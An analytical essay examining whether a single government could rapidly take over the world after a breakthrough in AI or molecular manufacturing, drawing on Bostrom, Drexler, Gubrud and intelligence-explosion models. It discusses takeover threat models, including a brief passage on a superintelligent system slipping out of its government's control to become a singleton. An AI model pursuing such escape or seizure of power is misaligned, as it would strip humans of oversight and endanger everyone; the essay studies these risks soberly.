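# Whether one government could quickly take over the world after a breakthrough in machine intelligence or nanotechnology

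## What a singleton is and how one government might create it

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) took the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, he writes that the agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

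This definition does not specify who the agency is or how it rules. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. Bostrom even counts a moral code that everyone follows, provided that its followers can monitor and enforce it. People living under a singleton may pursue quite different goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do now. However, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to threaten it. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that no participant can safely quit on its own.

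### Why hegemony falls short

Hegemony is the dominance of one state over others that remain independent and could still resist. The United States held something close to it in 1945, with about half of the world's industrial output and the only atomic bombs. But it could not stop the Soviet Union from testing its own bomb in August 1949, or decide who governed Poland. Washington also proposed an international authority over atomic energy, and Moscow refused. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* attributes the refusal to Stalin's recognition that the Western states would outvote him in the Security Council, which would have secured American dominance for a generation. Because its main rival could reject its plan for the most dangerous weapon in existence, the United States did not have the first of Bostrom's two powers.

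The United States was also not a singleton after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Its armed forces were far stronger than any other country's, but Russia kept enough missiles to destroy American cities, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 despite American opposition. The United States never set taxes in China or redrew India's borders. A hegemon can get its way on many things without having either power, so evidence that a new technology would make one country much stronger than the rest is not enough to show that it would create a singleton.

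### The breakthrough route

Bostrom claims that a singleton is a plausible outcome of many scenarios in which one agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology. Molecular nanotechnology, also called molecular manufacturing, is the proposed building of products atom by atom with machines that could also copy themselves. Nobody has built such a machine. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described the technology's central component, a general assembler, as a device that would build a wide range of structures with atomic precision from feedstock chemicals, energy and a detailed design.

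Technological leads usually shrink because other people copy the leader, buy the product, hire away the engineers or work out the method independently. Bostrom argues that an agency with a large enough lead could use its superiority to prevent others from catching up, above all in the technologies its own security depends on. He does not list the means, but sabotaging rival laboratories, controlling scarce materials and threatening force would all work. If the leader succeeds, an advantage that would otherwise have lasted a few years becomes permanent.

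Bostrom makes this argument in two sentences of the note, with a reference to *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology, and attaches no probability to it. He thinks it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but that opinion covers any route and any date. Part of his support for it is a long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. If that trend continues, it favours gradual integration, and it is very little evidence about whether one government could take over the world in a few years. He also warns that trying to create a singleton by force while opponents still hold significant power could be costly and risky.

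The 2002 paper describes two related scenarios in more detail. In the first, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and forms a world government. Bostrom says this depends on the system arising suddenly and becoming powerful enough to take over. In the second, which concerns nanotechnology, he assumes that all but the last few stages of the research are already in the open literature, so laboratories elsewhere will soon have assemblers too. A powerful nation or a coalition then has to get every other state to accept controls, by persuasion first and by force if persuasion fails. Bostrom uses this scenario to defend preemptive action against a catastrophe, and he does not present it as a plan for world rule. But it shows that the leader may have little time once the method is mostly public, because it must act before the others finish.

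A singleton could also come about slowly. Bostrom suggests that support for one might grow as people realize that separate states cannot solve certain problems. A war with weapons of mass destruction could speed this up, he suggests, much as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. The revised text of a companion paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), also discusses political initiatives, integration and cataclysms, but does not mention a takeover by one government after a breakthrough. States would have time to bargain over the terms of treaties and unions of this kind, which they would not have if the owner of a new technology conquered them.

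A superintelligent machine that no one could threaten or thwart would also meet the definition of a singleton, even if no government directed it. A government counts as having created a singleton only if its officials still control the AI that put them in that position. A takeover in which they lose control of their own system is a different route to a singleton.

### Decisive strategic advantage

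The breakthrough in machine intelligence could be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, or superintelligence, which is far more capable than humans in nearly every field. A country with AGI has in effect gained a large skilled workforce, which others may match with more people or more money. But a country with superintelligence might design weapons or strategies that its rivals could not understand in time.

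A decisive strategic advantage, a phrase from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is a set of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) presented the idea to an online reading group, whose participants applied it to historical cases. One of them, Joshua Fox, offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Others replied that the Spaniards had captured the opposing leaders, carried diseases to which the local people had no immunity, and fought beside large numbers of local allies. Spain also remained one power among several in Europe, so even its overwhelming advantage over two empires fell far short of an advantage over the whole world.

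Fox also suggested that the American bomb monopoly might have been decisive if the United States had attacked Soviet cities at once. Another participant doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and American bombers would have had to get past its air defences. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small group within the country would have found it hard. This helps explain why a government is a more likely candidate than a company or a laboratory. A government already has an army, a tax base and a share of the world economy, so it would need to multiply its power by less to take over the world.

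The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage is relative to its time, so a technology sufficient for world domination in the year 1000 might be inadequate today. It adds that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy, because the dominant party may also have to be safe from present and future attacks. For example, Russia and the United States can devastate each other, but neither can give the other orders.

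In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that authoritarian rulers could use it for world conquest. The nuclear comparison supports his case less than it seems to, because the one state that ever had a nuclear monopoly did not conquer the world with it and lost it within about four years. Aschenbrenner himself expects China to have a clear path to competing with the United States unless American laboratories become much more secure.

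### How fast is rapid

"Rapid" here means that months or a few years pass between the breakthrough and the point at which no other state can resist, which is too short a time for rivals to adapt. How much time rivals need depends on what they have to do. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its first atomic bomb four years and one month after the first American test. A rival that needed that long to match the breakthrough could not do so during a six-month takeover, but might during one that took five years.

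AI could shorten the period through an intelligence explosion, in which AI carries out AI research and so improves itself faster and faster. According to the unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness The Decade Ahead*, Aschenbrenner expects vastly superhuman systems about one year after AGI, which he equates with AI able to do any remote job. This forecast covers only the improvement of the software, and a government would need further time to build whatever the software had designed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that such an acceleration would force decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to make them. This would affect attackers and defenders alike, since the leading state's ministries are slow, as are parliaments, alliances and arms-control negotiators.

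### The six conditions

For one government to create a singleton by this route, all of the following must hold.

1. Capability jumps suddenly. In the reading group that Grace led, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the chance of a decisive advantage comes down to a rapid and unexpected jump, and that short of one he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. If progress is gradual and visible, other states can invest in time.

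2. One government has a large lead, meaning that its nearest rival will reach the same capability only much later. A jump that every major power makes within the same few weeks leaves all of them stronger and none of them dominant. The lead has to last longer than the leader needs to exploit it.

3. The leader can convert the lead into decisive power. It might do so by force, for example by disarming its rivals, or by growth, if its economy expands until the others no longer count.

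4. Those in charge are willing to use the advantage. They may shrink from the risk of failure or from the killing, or their own laws and citizens may stop them.

5. Resistance fails. Rivals can steal the technology, form alliances, threaten nuclear retaliation or attack before the leader is ready, and the leader has to defeat or forestall every such response.

6. Control lasts. Bostrom notes that a singleton assured of stability would need to lack external competitors and also to regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge could arise. An empire that covered the world for ten years and then broke up would have carried out a takeover without becoming a singleton.

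The probability of the whole is a product. Let C1 to C6 stand for the conditions in this order. Then

P(singleton by this route) = P(C1) × P(C2, given C1) × P(C3, given C1 and C2) × … × P(C6, given C1 to C5).

If each of the six factors is 0.5, the product is about 1.6%. If each is 0.9, it is about 53%. With five factors at 0.9 and the sixth at 0.1, it is about 6%, so one weak condition is enough to make the outcome unlikely. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured any of the factors. Modest differences of opinion about each step can change the answer greatly, since someone who considers every condition "fairly possible" (0.5) will reach an estimate more than thirty times lower than someone who considers every condition "very probable" (0.9).

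The words "given C1" are easy to overlook, but omitting them can make the answer badly wrong, because one cause may make several of the conditions more likely. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress turns out to be very fast, and that each condition has a probability of 0.9 if it does and 0.1 if it does not. Suppose also that the conditions are independent within each of these two cases. Each condition then has an overall probability of 0.5, and multiplying the six together would again give 1.6%. The correct figure is about 27%, almost all of it from the case in which progress is fast. Learning that the first condition holds would raise the probability of the second from 0.5 to 0.82.

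The result also depends on how one divides the route into conditions. An analyst who split each condition in two and kept guessing 0.5 would get about 0.02%, although nothing in the world had changed. Having alternatives raises the chance of conversion, because the leader needs only force or growth to succeed. If each had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 51%. Fast progress can also hurt the leader, because rivals who see it happening have a strong reason to attack while they still can.

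## How molecular manufacturing could upset the balance of power

Molecular manufacturing could help one state overpower the others mainly by letting it produce weapons very quickly. A country that wants more missiles today has to build factories and train workers, which takes time. If it had a machine that could copy itself, the number of machines would double with each round of copying. Once there were enough, the country would switch them all to making weapons, sensors or specialised factories.

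In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005), a report for the German Foundation for Peace Research, the physicist Jürgen Altmann writes that an assembler would mechanically move each small building block to where it should bond. Ribosomes in living cells do something similar when they read a genetic code and join amino acids into proteins.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes Drexler's 1992 design for a whole factory, which has no free-roaming robots. Small organic molecules would enter in solution, a mechanism would sort and orient them, and ten stages of progressively larger machines would join them into progressively larger parts. The factory would make an object of about 1 kg, some 20 cm across, in about an hour. To copy itself, it would have to make all the parts of a second factory.

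### The arithmetic of doubling

A kilogram of machinery that doubles thirty times becomes 2^30 kilograms, or about a million tonnes, the weight of ten large aircraft carriers. This takes a month at one doubling a day, or two and a half years at one doubling a month.

Suppose two states begin with the same amount of machinery and double it at the same pace, but one begins earlier. The ratio between their stocks is

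ratio = 2^(L/T)

where L is the lead and T is the time one doubling takes. A rival that starts ten doublings late has 1/1,024 of the leader's stock, or about a thousandth. What a lead of a given length is worth therefore depends on the speed of copying.

| Time for one doubling | Time from 1 kg to about a million tonnes | Leader's stock compared with that of a rival starting 30 days later |
|---|---|---|
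| 1 day | 30 days | about a billion to one |
| 3 days | 90 days | about a thousand to one |
| 30 days | 2.5 years | two to one |
| 1 year | 30 years | 1.06 to one |

Published guesses are at the fast end. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, suggested that mature machines might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes, though he expected early ones to be slower. Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, described portable appliances that produce their own weight every day. The prediction market question *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* uses a threshold from the researcher Ben Snodin, which requires a system to make its own weight in products at least every three days for $1,000 per kilogram or less. Nobody has tested any of these figures on a working machine. A machine that makes its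 own weight in products in a day can double in a day only if it can make all its own parts.

A rival can close the gap more easily than one would expect from the ratios. If the leader's machinery doubles every 30 days, and a rival starts 300 days later with machinery that doubles every 20 days, both will have a million tonnes on day 900. The rival could also make up for ten doublings by starting with a tonne of machinery instead of a kilogram. And once the leader runs short of materials, its growth stops while the rival's continues. With one doubling a day and a ceiling of a million tonnes, a state with a ten-day lead would reach the ceiling on day 30 and have ten days at full strength before its rival matched it in quantity on day 40.

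### What would slow the growth

Energy is one limit. Nobody knows how much a self-copying factory would use, but a rough estimate can assume the same rate as aluminium smelting, about 15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. At that rate, the last of the thirty doublings, which adds just over half a million tonnes, would take about 8 terawatt-hours. Doing it in one day would use roughly two thirds of the electricity the United States generates in a day. If it took a month, about eleven large nuclear reactors would be enough. The limit matters much less early on, since a single mid-sized power station could support daily doubling up to a thousand tonnes.

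The same doubling would need at least half a million tonnes of feedstock. Drexler's design uses small organic molecules, and half a million tonnes is roughly the world's daily output of ethylene, the organic chemical that industry makes in the largest quantity. A machine that could use air, soil or seawater would avoid the problem, but it would have to do much more chemistry.

Heat limits the fastest proposals. If building a machine took 15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, roughly what aluminium smelting uses, one that copied itself every fifteen minutes would draw 60 kilowatts for each kilogram of its weight. If half of this became heat, that heat could bring the machine's weight in water from room temperature to boiling in about eleven seconds. The process would have to be far more efficient than smelting or run more slowly.

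Design and testing may take longest. However quickly a government could copy its factories, it would still have to design a missile that works, test it in flight, find its faults and learn how to use it in a campaign. If testing took a year, it would hardly matter whether the machinery doubled in a day or a week. Treder expects cheap, rapid prototyping to shorten this work, and Drexler suggested that engineers could design products before the first assembler existed. But a government would be taking an enormous risk if it tried to conquer the world with weapons it had designed on computers and never used.

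### Drexler's warning and Gubrud's arms race

Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that a state with replicating assemblers could quickly build advanced weapons in large numbers, or use the assemblers themselves to wage a kind of germ warfare. It could also use advanced AI to design the weapons and plan the fighting. He also worried about how such a state would treat its own citizens. Rulers have always needed workers and soldiers, which has limited how badly they could treat their people, but a ruler with replicators and capable AI could do without them. Drexler wanted the democracies to develop the technology first and to build automated defences against its misuse.

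His warning about conquest is most serious if one state is well ahead. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, thought it more likely that several states would get the technology at about the same time. He saw no race in 1997, because no one was close. He expected the United States, Japan and Europe to start one once assemblers seemed about five years away, and countries such as Russia, China, India and Israel to join. He thought the cost of the research would fall steeply with time, so even a very expensive American programme would put the United States only a few years ahead. If the programme succeeded, the United States would have at most those few years to decide whether to impose a world order in which no competitor could arise.

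Gubrud mainly argues that rough equality would be dangerous. A state that fell one generation of replicators behind a rival would have roughly half the rival's forces, and he thought a few-to-one imbalance might be enough for a successful surprise attack. So no state could safely wait once a hostile rival had begun to build. A state that knew its technology was slightly worse might start early and in secret. An established power that saw a challenger growing quickly might launch a preventive war.

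He expected the pressure to strike first to be greatest at sea and in space, where opposing weapons would mix. An attacker could send its order in advance and strike everywhere at once, while the victim's forces could respond only as fast as signals reached them. As both sides added weapons, the distance between opponents would shrink, leaving less time to react. Small, numerous sensors would also find missile submarines, which helped keep the Cold War stable because they could hide.

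Gubrud expects large-scale rearmament and war among several powers, and he considers it implausible that any nation will ever have a large enough advantage to disarm all the others. He also thinks that threatened states could use the new factories to expand their nuclear arsenals to hundreds of thousands or even millions of warheads. A war between two such states would be more likely to destroy both than to leave one of them ruling the world.

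Gubrud assumes both that the rivals are roughly equal and that copying is fast, but these assumptions do not fit well together. Two states that develop assemblers a month apart after years of research look like equals. But if an assembler can copy itself in fifteen minutes, a month is 2,880 generations, and the first state could use up its available materials before the second had built anything. The rivals stay equal only if copying is slow compared with the gap between them. In that case, a state would have to delay for a long time to fall a generation behind, so it would feel less pressure to rush. Fast copying therefore makes a single winner more likely than Gubrud allows, provided that the leader is ready to act within days and can deal with its rivals' nuclear weapons.

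Gubrud's solution is an integrated international security system, which he calls "in effect a single global regime". States would create it by agreement rather than conquest, and would keep their local laws. If it could enforce its rules against every member, it would be close to a singleton.

### Trade and the spread of the technology

Treder, who co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a think tank, also argues that the threat of mutual nuclear destruction and nations' dependence on one another's goods have prevented a third world war. Molecular manufacturing would let a country make most of what it needs from local materials, so it would lose less by quarrelling with its suppliers and customers. He gives China as an example of economic dependence. At the time, it relied on more than $40 billion a year in foreign investment and could face violent unrest if other countries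 stopped buying its products.

Trade's effect on the chance of a takeover is less clear than its effect on the chance of war. Self-sufficient states would have fewer economic reasons to keep the peace, but the leader could no longer coerce them by cutting off oil, machinery or chips. They might also have less reason to seize foreign resources, though Gubrud expects states to compete for newly usable territory in the oceans and in space.

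Treder also expects the technology to spread to more countries than nuclear weapons have. Nuclear programmes need large industrial plants, which other governments can track, whereas an owner of molecular factories could make vast numbers of weapons overnight from an approved design. No government would know how strong its neighbours were, and some might strike early to stop the technology from spreading. *Small Machines, Big Choices*, by Treder and Phoenix, includes among the dangers both a fast arms race that leads to global war and oppressive worldwide government. They consider the time needed to develop the technology a major unknown in judging these risks. If many countries, and even groups within them, acquired it, as Treder fears, there would be many centres of power, the opposite of a singleton.

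### Ordinary military nanotechnology

Most of what armies call nanotechnology consists of materials and devices with very small features, which are made in ordinary factories, not self-copying ones. Altmann's examples include carbon nanotubes, which have about 100 times the tensile strength of steel at a sixth of its density, tiny sensors, guns without metal parts, and implants that release drugs into a soldier's body. Such products can make a weapon lighter or more accurate. But an army that wants twice as many of them needs roughly twice the factory capacity, so the doubling arithmetic for self-copying factories does not apply.

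Altmann says that molecular manufacturing does not obviously contradict the laws of nature and that people should take it seriously as a possibility in principle, but he leaves it out of his detailed assessment for lack of space. In 2005 he judged that most military uses of ordinary nanotechnology were ten or more years away, and he expected no marked change in nuclear weapons. The United States was then spending 4 to 10 times as much on military nanotechnology research as the rest of the world together. This did not give it a comparable lead in the underlying science, because total public spending was much more even, at $700–800 million each in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and the remaining countries in 2003.

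Nine years later, in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, Margaret Kosal of the Georgia Institute of Technology considered the claim that military nanotechnology could change the balance of power even more than nuclear weapons had. She cites a 1995 speech by the retired American admiral David Jeremiah as a source for this claim. Kosal (2014) found that weapons able to alter the geopolitical landscape remained "to be realized". Companies were already producing nanomaterials by the tonne for sunscreens, paints and electronics, without any such effect. She also argues that news of discoveries now travels so fast that sole ownership of a new technology is no longer enough, and may be impossible. This is evidence against a large lead in ordinary nanotechnology, but weaker evidence about a secret project to build an assembler.

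### The dispute over feasibility

The best-known critic of the assembler was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes. *Drexler Smalley Debate*, a 2003 exchange in the American Chemical Society's magazine C&EN, gives his two main objections. The "fat fingers" problem is that a machine would need several arms to control all the atoms in a reaction, and the arms, themselves made of atoms, would not fit into so small a space. The "sticky fingers" problem is that atoms would bond to the arm that carried them and could not be released.

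Drexler replied that Smalley had criticised a design nobody had proposed. In an open letter on the website of the Foresight Institute, an organisation he co-founded to promote nanotechnology, he wrote that assemblers would position reactive molecules, not individual atoms. Enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without fingers to hold each atom. Smalley then questioned how far that comparison held, because enzymes work in water and cannot make most of the hard materials Drexler had in mind. The Foresight Institute presented his answer as an admission that enzyme-like assemblers could work.

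Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since ribosomes exist. But ribosomes show only that molecular machines can make proteins, not that they could make diamond, motors or copies of a factory. Altmann thought the exchange had clarified little. He also knew of no peer-reviewed paper that criticised the basic concept, perhaps because the concept was sound or perhaps only because most chemists had ignored it.

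In the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a US National Academies committee considered complex molecular manufacturing systems as well as molecular self-assembly, in which parts find their own places. Congress had asked about self-assembly, and the committee chose to add the manufacturing systems. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee described the theoretical work as "visionary engineering analysis" and found the reliability of such systems very difficult to predict. It saw no experiments that could support a prediction and recommended that some be done. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) still found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive.

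### What existing tools can do

Researchers can already place single atoms. In 1989 Don Eigler of IBM used the needle of a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials, which took about 22 hours at a temperature near absolute zero. In 2022 the American company Zyvex Labs announced a commercial machine that uses such a needle to remove hydrogen from a silicon surface in lines about 0.77 nanometres wide. These tools make small patterns on flat surfaces. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so a needle that placed a million atoms every second would take more than a trillion years to place them all. Atomic placement can produce large objects only if enormous numbers of machines work at once, which is why the proposals depend on machines that copy themselves.

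DNA nanotechnology can produce structures in large numbers because the parts assemble themselves in solution. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, about 200 short strands fold one long strand into a shape some 100 nanometres across. Chemists can attach other molecules at points about 6 nanometres apart, roughly forty times the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. Errors are common. Maximilian Strauss and colleagues reported in 2018 that a given strand was present in 48% to 95% of the structures, depending on its position. Even if each of 200 strands had an independent 95% chance of being in place, only about one structure in 29,000 would be complete.

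Proteins are the most capable molecular machines that people can now design. A bacterial ribosome builds them by adding roughly 20 amino acids a second, and gets about one in several thousand wrong. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design, and in 2025 his laboratory reported AI-designed enzymes that split ester bonds in several chemical steps. That year, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University also used AI to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked. These viruses can reproduce only by taking over the machinery of a living bacterium.

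Bacteria show that fast molecular self-copying is possible, since *Escherichia coli* can double in about 20 minutes, close to Gubrud's figure. But a bacterium grows in water, from soft materials, and makes more bacteria. A self-copying factory would have to make many kinds of stiff parts, assemble them, supply them with power and instructions, and keep errors rare. If it had a million parts and got one in ten thousand wrong, each copy would contain about a hundred faulty parts, and a faulty factory would make worse copies. Cells repair some of their errors, and badly damaged cells die. An artificial system would need some equivalent way to handle errors.

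Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) concluded in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* that the technology was still at an early stage, and that its uses were mostly in specialised fields that did not form a unified discipline. They complained that older, speculative papers dominate the literature. Laboratory results since then have improved individual components, especially proteins, but by October 2026 nobody had demonstrated a general-purpose molecular factory of any size, let alone one that copied itself.

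### Timelines and the role of AI

Few people have published a probability that the technology will arrive by a given date. In 2022, Snodin guessed that advanced nanotechnology had about a 4–5% chance of arriving by 2040, but warned that the number was unstable, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*. *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* gives his estimate as 1–2% without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. At least half of his overall probability therefore comes from scenarios where such AI arrives. Anyone who now expects it sooner than Snodin did in 2022 has a reason to raise the overall figure, even without new results in nanotechnology.

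On this view, molecular manufacturing would be a product of superintelligence, and a government would be unlikely to develop it before then through a separate breakthrough. 80,000 Hours notes that automating science could bring it much sooner. Gubrud similarly wrote in 1997 that human-level AI could enormously speed up early work on nanosystems. He thought it would be especially dangerous if assemblers arrived after advanced AI, because they would then probably go from breakthrough to full deployment too fast to control. If assemblers came early, the world would have more time to understand them.

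An AI could design thousands of molecular machines before any existed, but laboratories would still have to build the first one with the microscopes, DNA and proteins they have. Each failed reaction would cause a delay, which faster thinking could shorten but not eliminate. The state with the best AI would probably also lead in nanotechnology, and the size of that lead would depend largely on how far ahead its AI was and how quickly that AI improved.

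## How quickly machine intelligence could improve

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would unquestionably follow. Companies that build AI now use it for much of their own research. People disagree about how much each improvement speeds up the next. A government that hoped to take over the world with AI would need this effect to be strong, because slow progress would give its rivals time to respond.

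### The feedback loop

Researchers at an AI company look for better algorithms, better training data and cheaper ways to run their models. When they succeed, the next model is more capable or costs less to use. The company then uses that model for the same research, so the next improvement comes sooner.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on software because a company can put an improved model to work almost immediately, while better chips usually need years of construction and manufacturing. They calculate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least several million top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, co-wrote the paper with, among others, employees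 of OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that have a commercial interest in how capable people think AI will become.

Progress in machine intelligence could look sudden from outside even if the trend were smooth. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that the research effort AI can supply grows about 25-fold a year, because each year companies have 2.5 times as much computing power for running models and each unit of it does ten times as much work. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. At those rates, AI research effort would go from 1% of human effort to matching it in about 17 months, and would be about 24 times human effort a year later. Forethought concludes that a century of technological progress could take less than a decade. But technological progress also depends on things other than research effort.

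Several things can slow the loop. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and a thousand extra researchers will partly duplicate one another's work. They also need computing power for experiments and data for training, and people may still have to do some of the tasks. Training a leading model can take three months or more, however capable its designers are.

A single step that AI does not improve can limit overall progress. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any computing power, the total needed only halves. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call a burst of progress that ends this way a "growth spurt".

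### A simple model

Let r be the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, doubles once. Software capability here means how much useful AI work a fixed stock of computers can do. If AI supplies all the research, doubling the software also doubles the amount of research done each month. But each doubling of the software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The time for each doubling therefore changes by the factor

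2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

With r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the work.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) | Improvement needed before progress is ten times as fast |
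|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | about 510 years | never happens |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 7.2 years | never happens |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 years | never happens |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years | a millionfold |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1.7 years | about 130-fold |

Nobody can yet measure r in a fully automated laboratory. Researchers estimate it by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the research behind it grew. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing in 2025 for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) also concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In a companion report for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought there was about a 60% chance that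 a software explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

Cunningham and colleagues put the same ratio, r, at about 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. However, they cite estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. If efficiency grew that fast and inputs still tripled, r would be about 2.1, which implies an explosion rather than steady growth.

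Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast as today within about 18 months of full automation. In the simple model with a six-month first doubling, reaching that speed takes about 19 months at r = 1.9 but four years at r = 1.2. At r = 1.2, the software would also have to improve a millionfold first, and it might reach some limit before then.

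### Whether fixed computing power would stop the loop

The model leaves out experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its products, and most of the rest for experiments. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand and the company had no more chips, each researcher could use only a thousandth as much computing power. They might make up for this by choosing experiments better, or spend most of their time waiting for results.

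Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu studied how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of research labour and computing power, to estimate how well the labour can replace the computing power. The results were inconclusive. If experiments have to grow with the largest models, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible without more chips, according to Chan and colleagues. It remains possible if researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

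Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, which supports the second view. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithmic progress in the initial training of language models had been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the best ideas may therefore help only when there is more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which capability stops rising soon after computing power does, no matter how good the algorithms become.

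Another possible explanation for this history is that AI companies looked for methods that would work well on a large scale because they expected to have much more computing power every year. If millions of AI researchers had to work with a fixed number of chips, they would have reason to look for different methods. We can't tell from past data whether this explanation is right, because no company has faced those conditions. A company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and see which made more progress, but Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive.

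Eth and Davidson consider costly experiments and months-long training runs the two most important further obstacles, and think there may be ways around both. For instance, a company could keep improving an existing model instead of training each new one from scratch. The world's computing power for AI is also doubling about every seven months. This would help a government over several years, but chips due in two years would arrive too late for a six-month race.

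A lack of data may slow AI progress in some fields more than others. In mathematics and programming, AI can generate its own practice problems, and a computer can quickly check the answers. In biology, many answers have to come from slow and expensive laboratory work. Weapons are likely to be similar, since designs have to be tested in the real world.

### How long each round takes

Taken literally, the simple model implies infinite capability in a finite time whenever r is above 1. With r = 2 and a six-month first doubling, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months. Hardly anyone believes this would happen. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it would require what he calls the generation time, the time needed to build one generation of AI and use it to build the next, to fall towards zero quickly enough.

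In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if AI took over the work of making computers faster and the first doubling of their speed took two years. AI researchers running on those computers would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. At this rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if each round of improvement had to last at least a month, there could be no more than 48 rounds in that time, and the total improvement would be finite however large the gain from each round.

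Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that progress would first speed up as machines replaced people, then continue at a high but steady percentage rate, and finally level off. This makes an infinite explosion less likely, but a takeover does not require one. If AI made research ten times as fast, and research never sped up again, a decade's progress would take only a year.

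A speed-up of that size would make a short lead much more valuable. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer with a three-month lead has algorithms about 1.3 times as efficient as its rival's. At ten times that pace, they would be about 16 times as efficient. The leader would gain less if its rival accelerated at the same time and was soon only a week or two behind.

### The case for gradual change

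In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes one of the best-known cases against an intelligence explosion. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and that physical resources run out. He also doubts that large increases in computing power produce equally large increases in intelligence.

Thorstad's best example of the first point is the computer chip. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that keeping up the doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This shows strongly diminishing returns, but it does not show that a feedback loop would fade. Research effort doubled about four times while chip density doubled more than twenty times, so r is about 5. In the simple model, progress in a technology with that value would explode if the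 technology could supply its own researchers. Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and resources are stronger, because the model leaves both out.

His doubt about intelligence depends on how one measures it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the standard player rating, while their computing power grew exponentially. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale measures how much military or economic power an extra unit of intelligence would bring.

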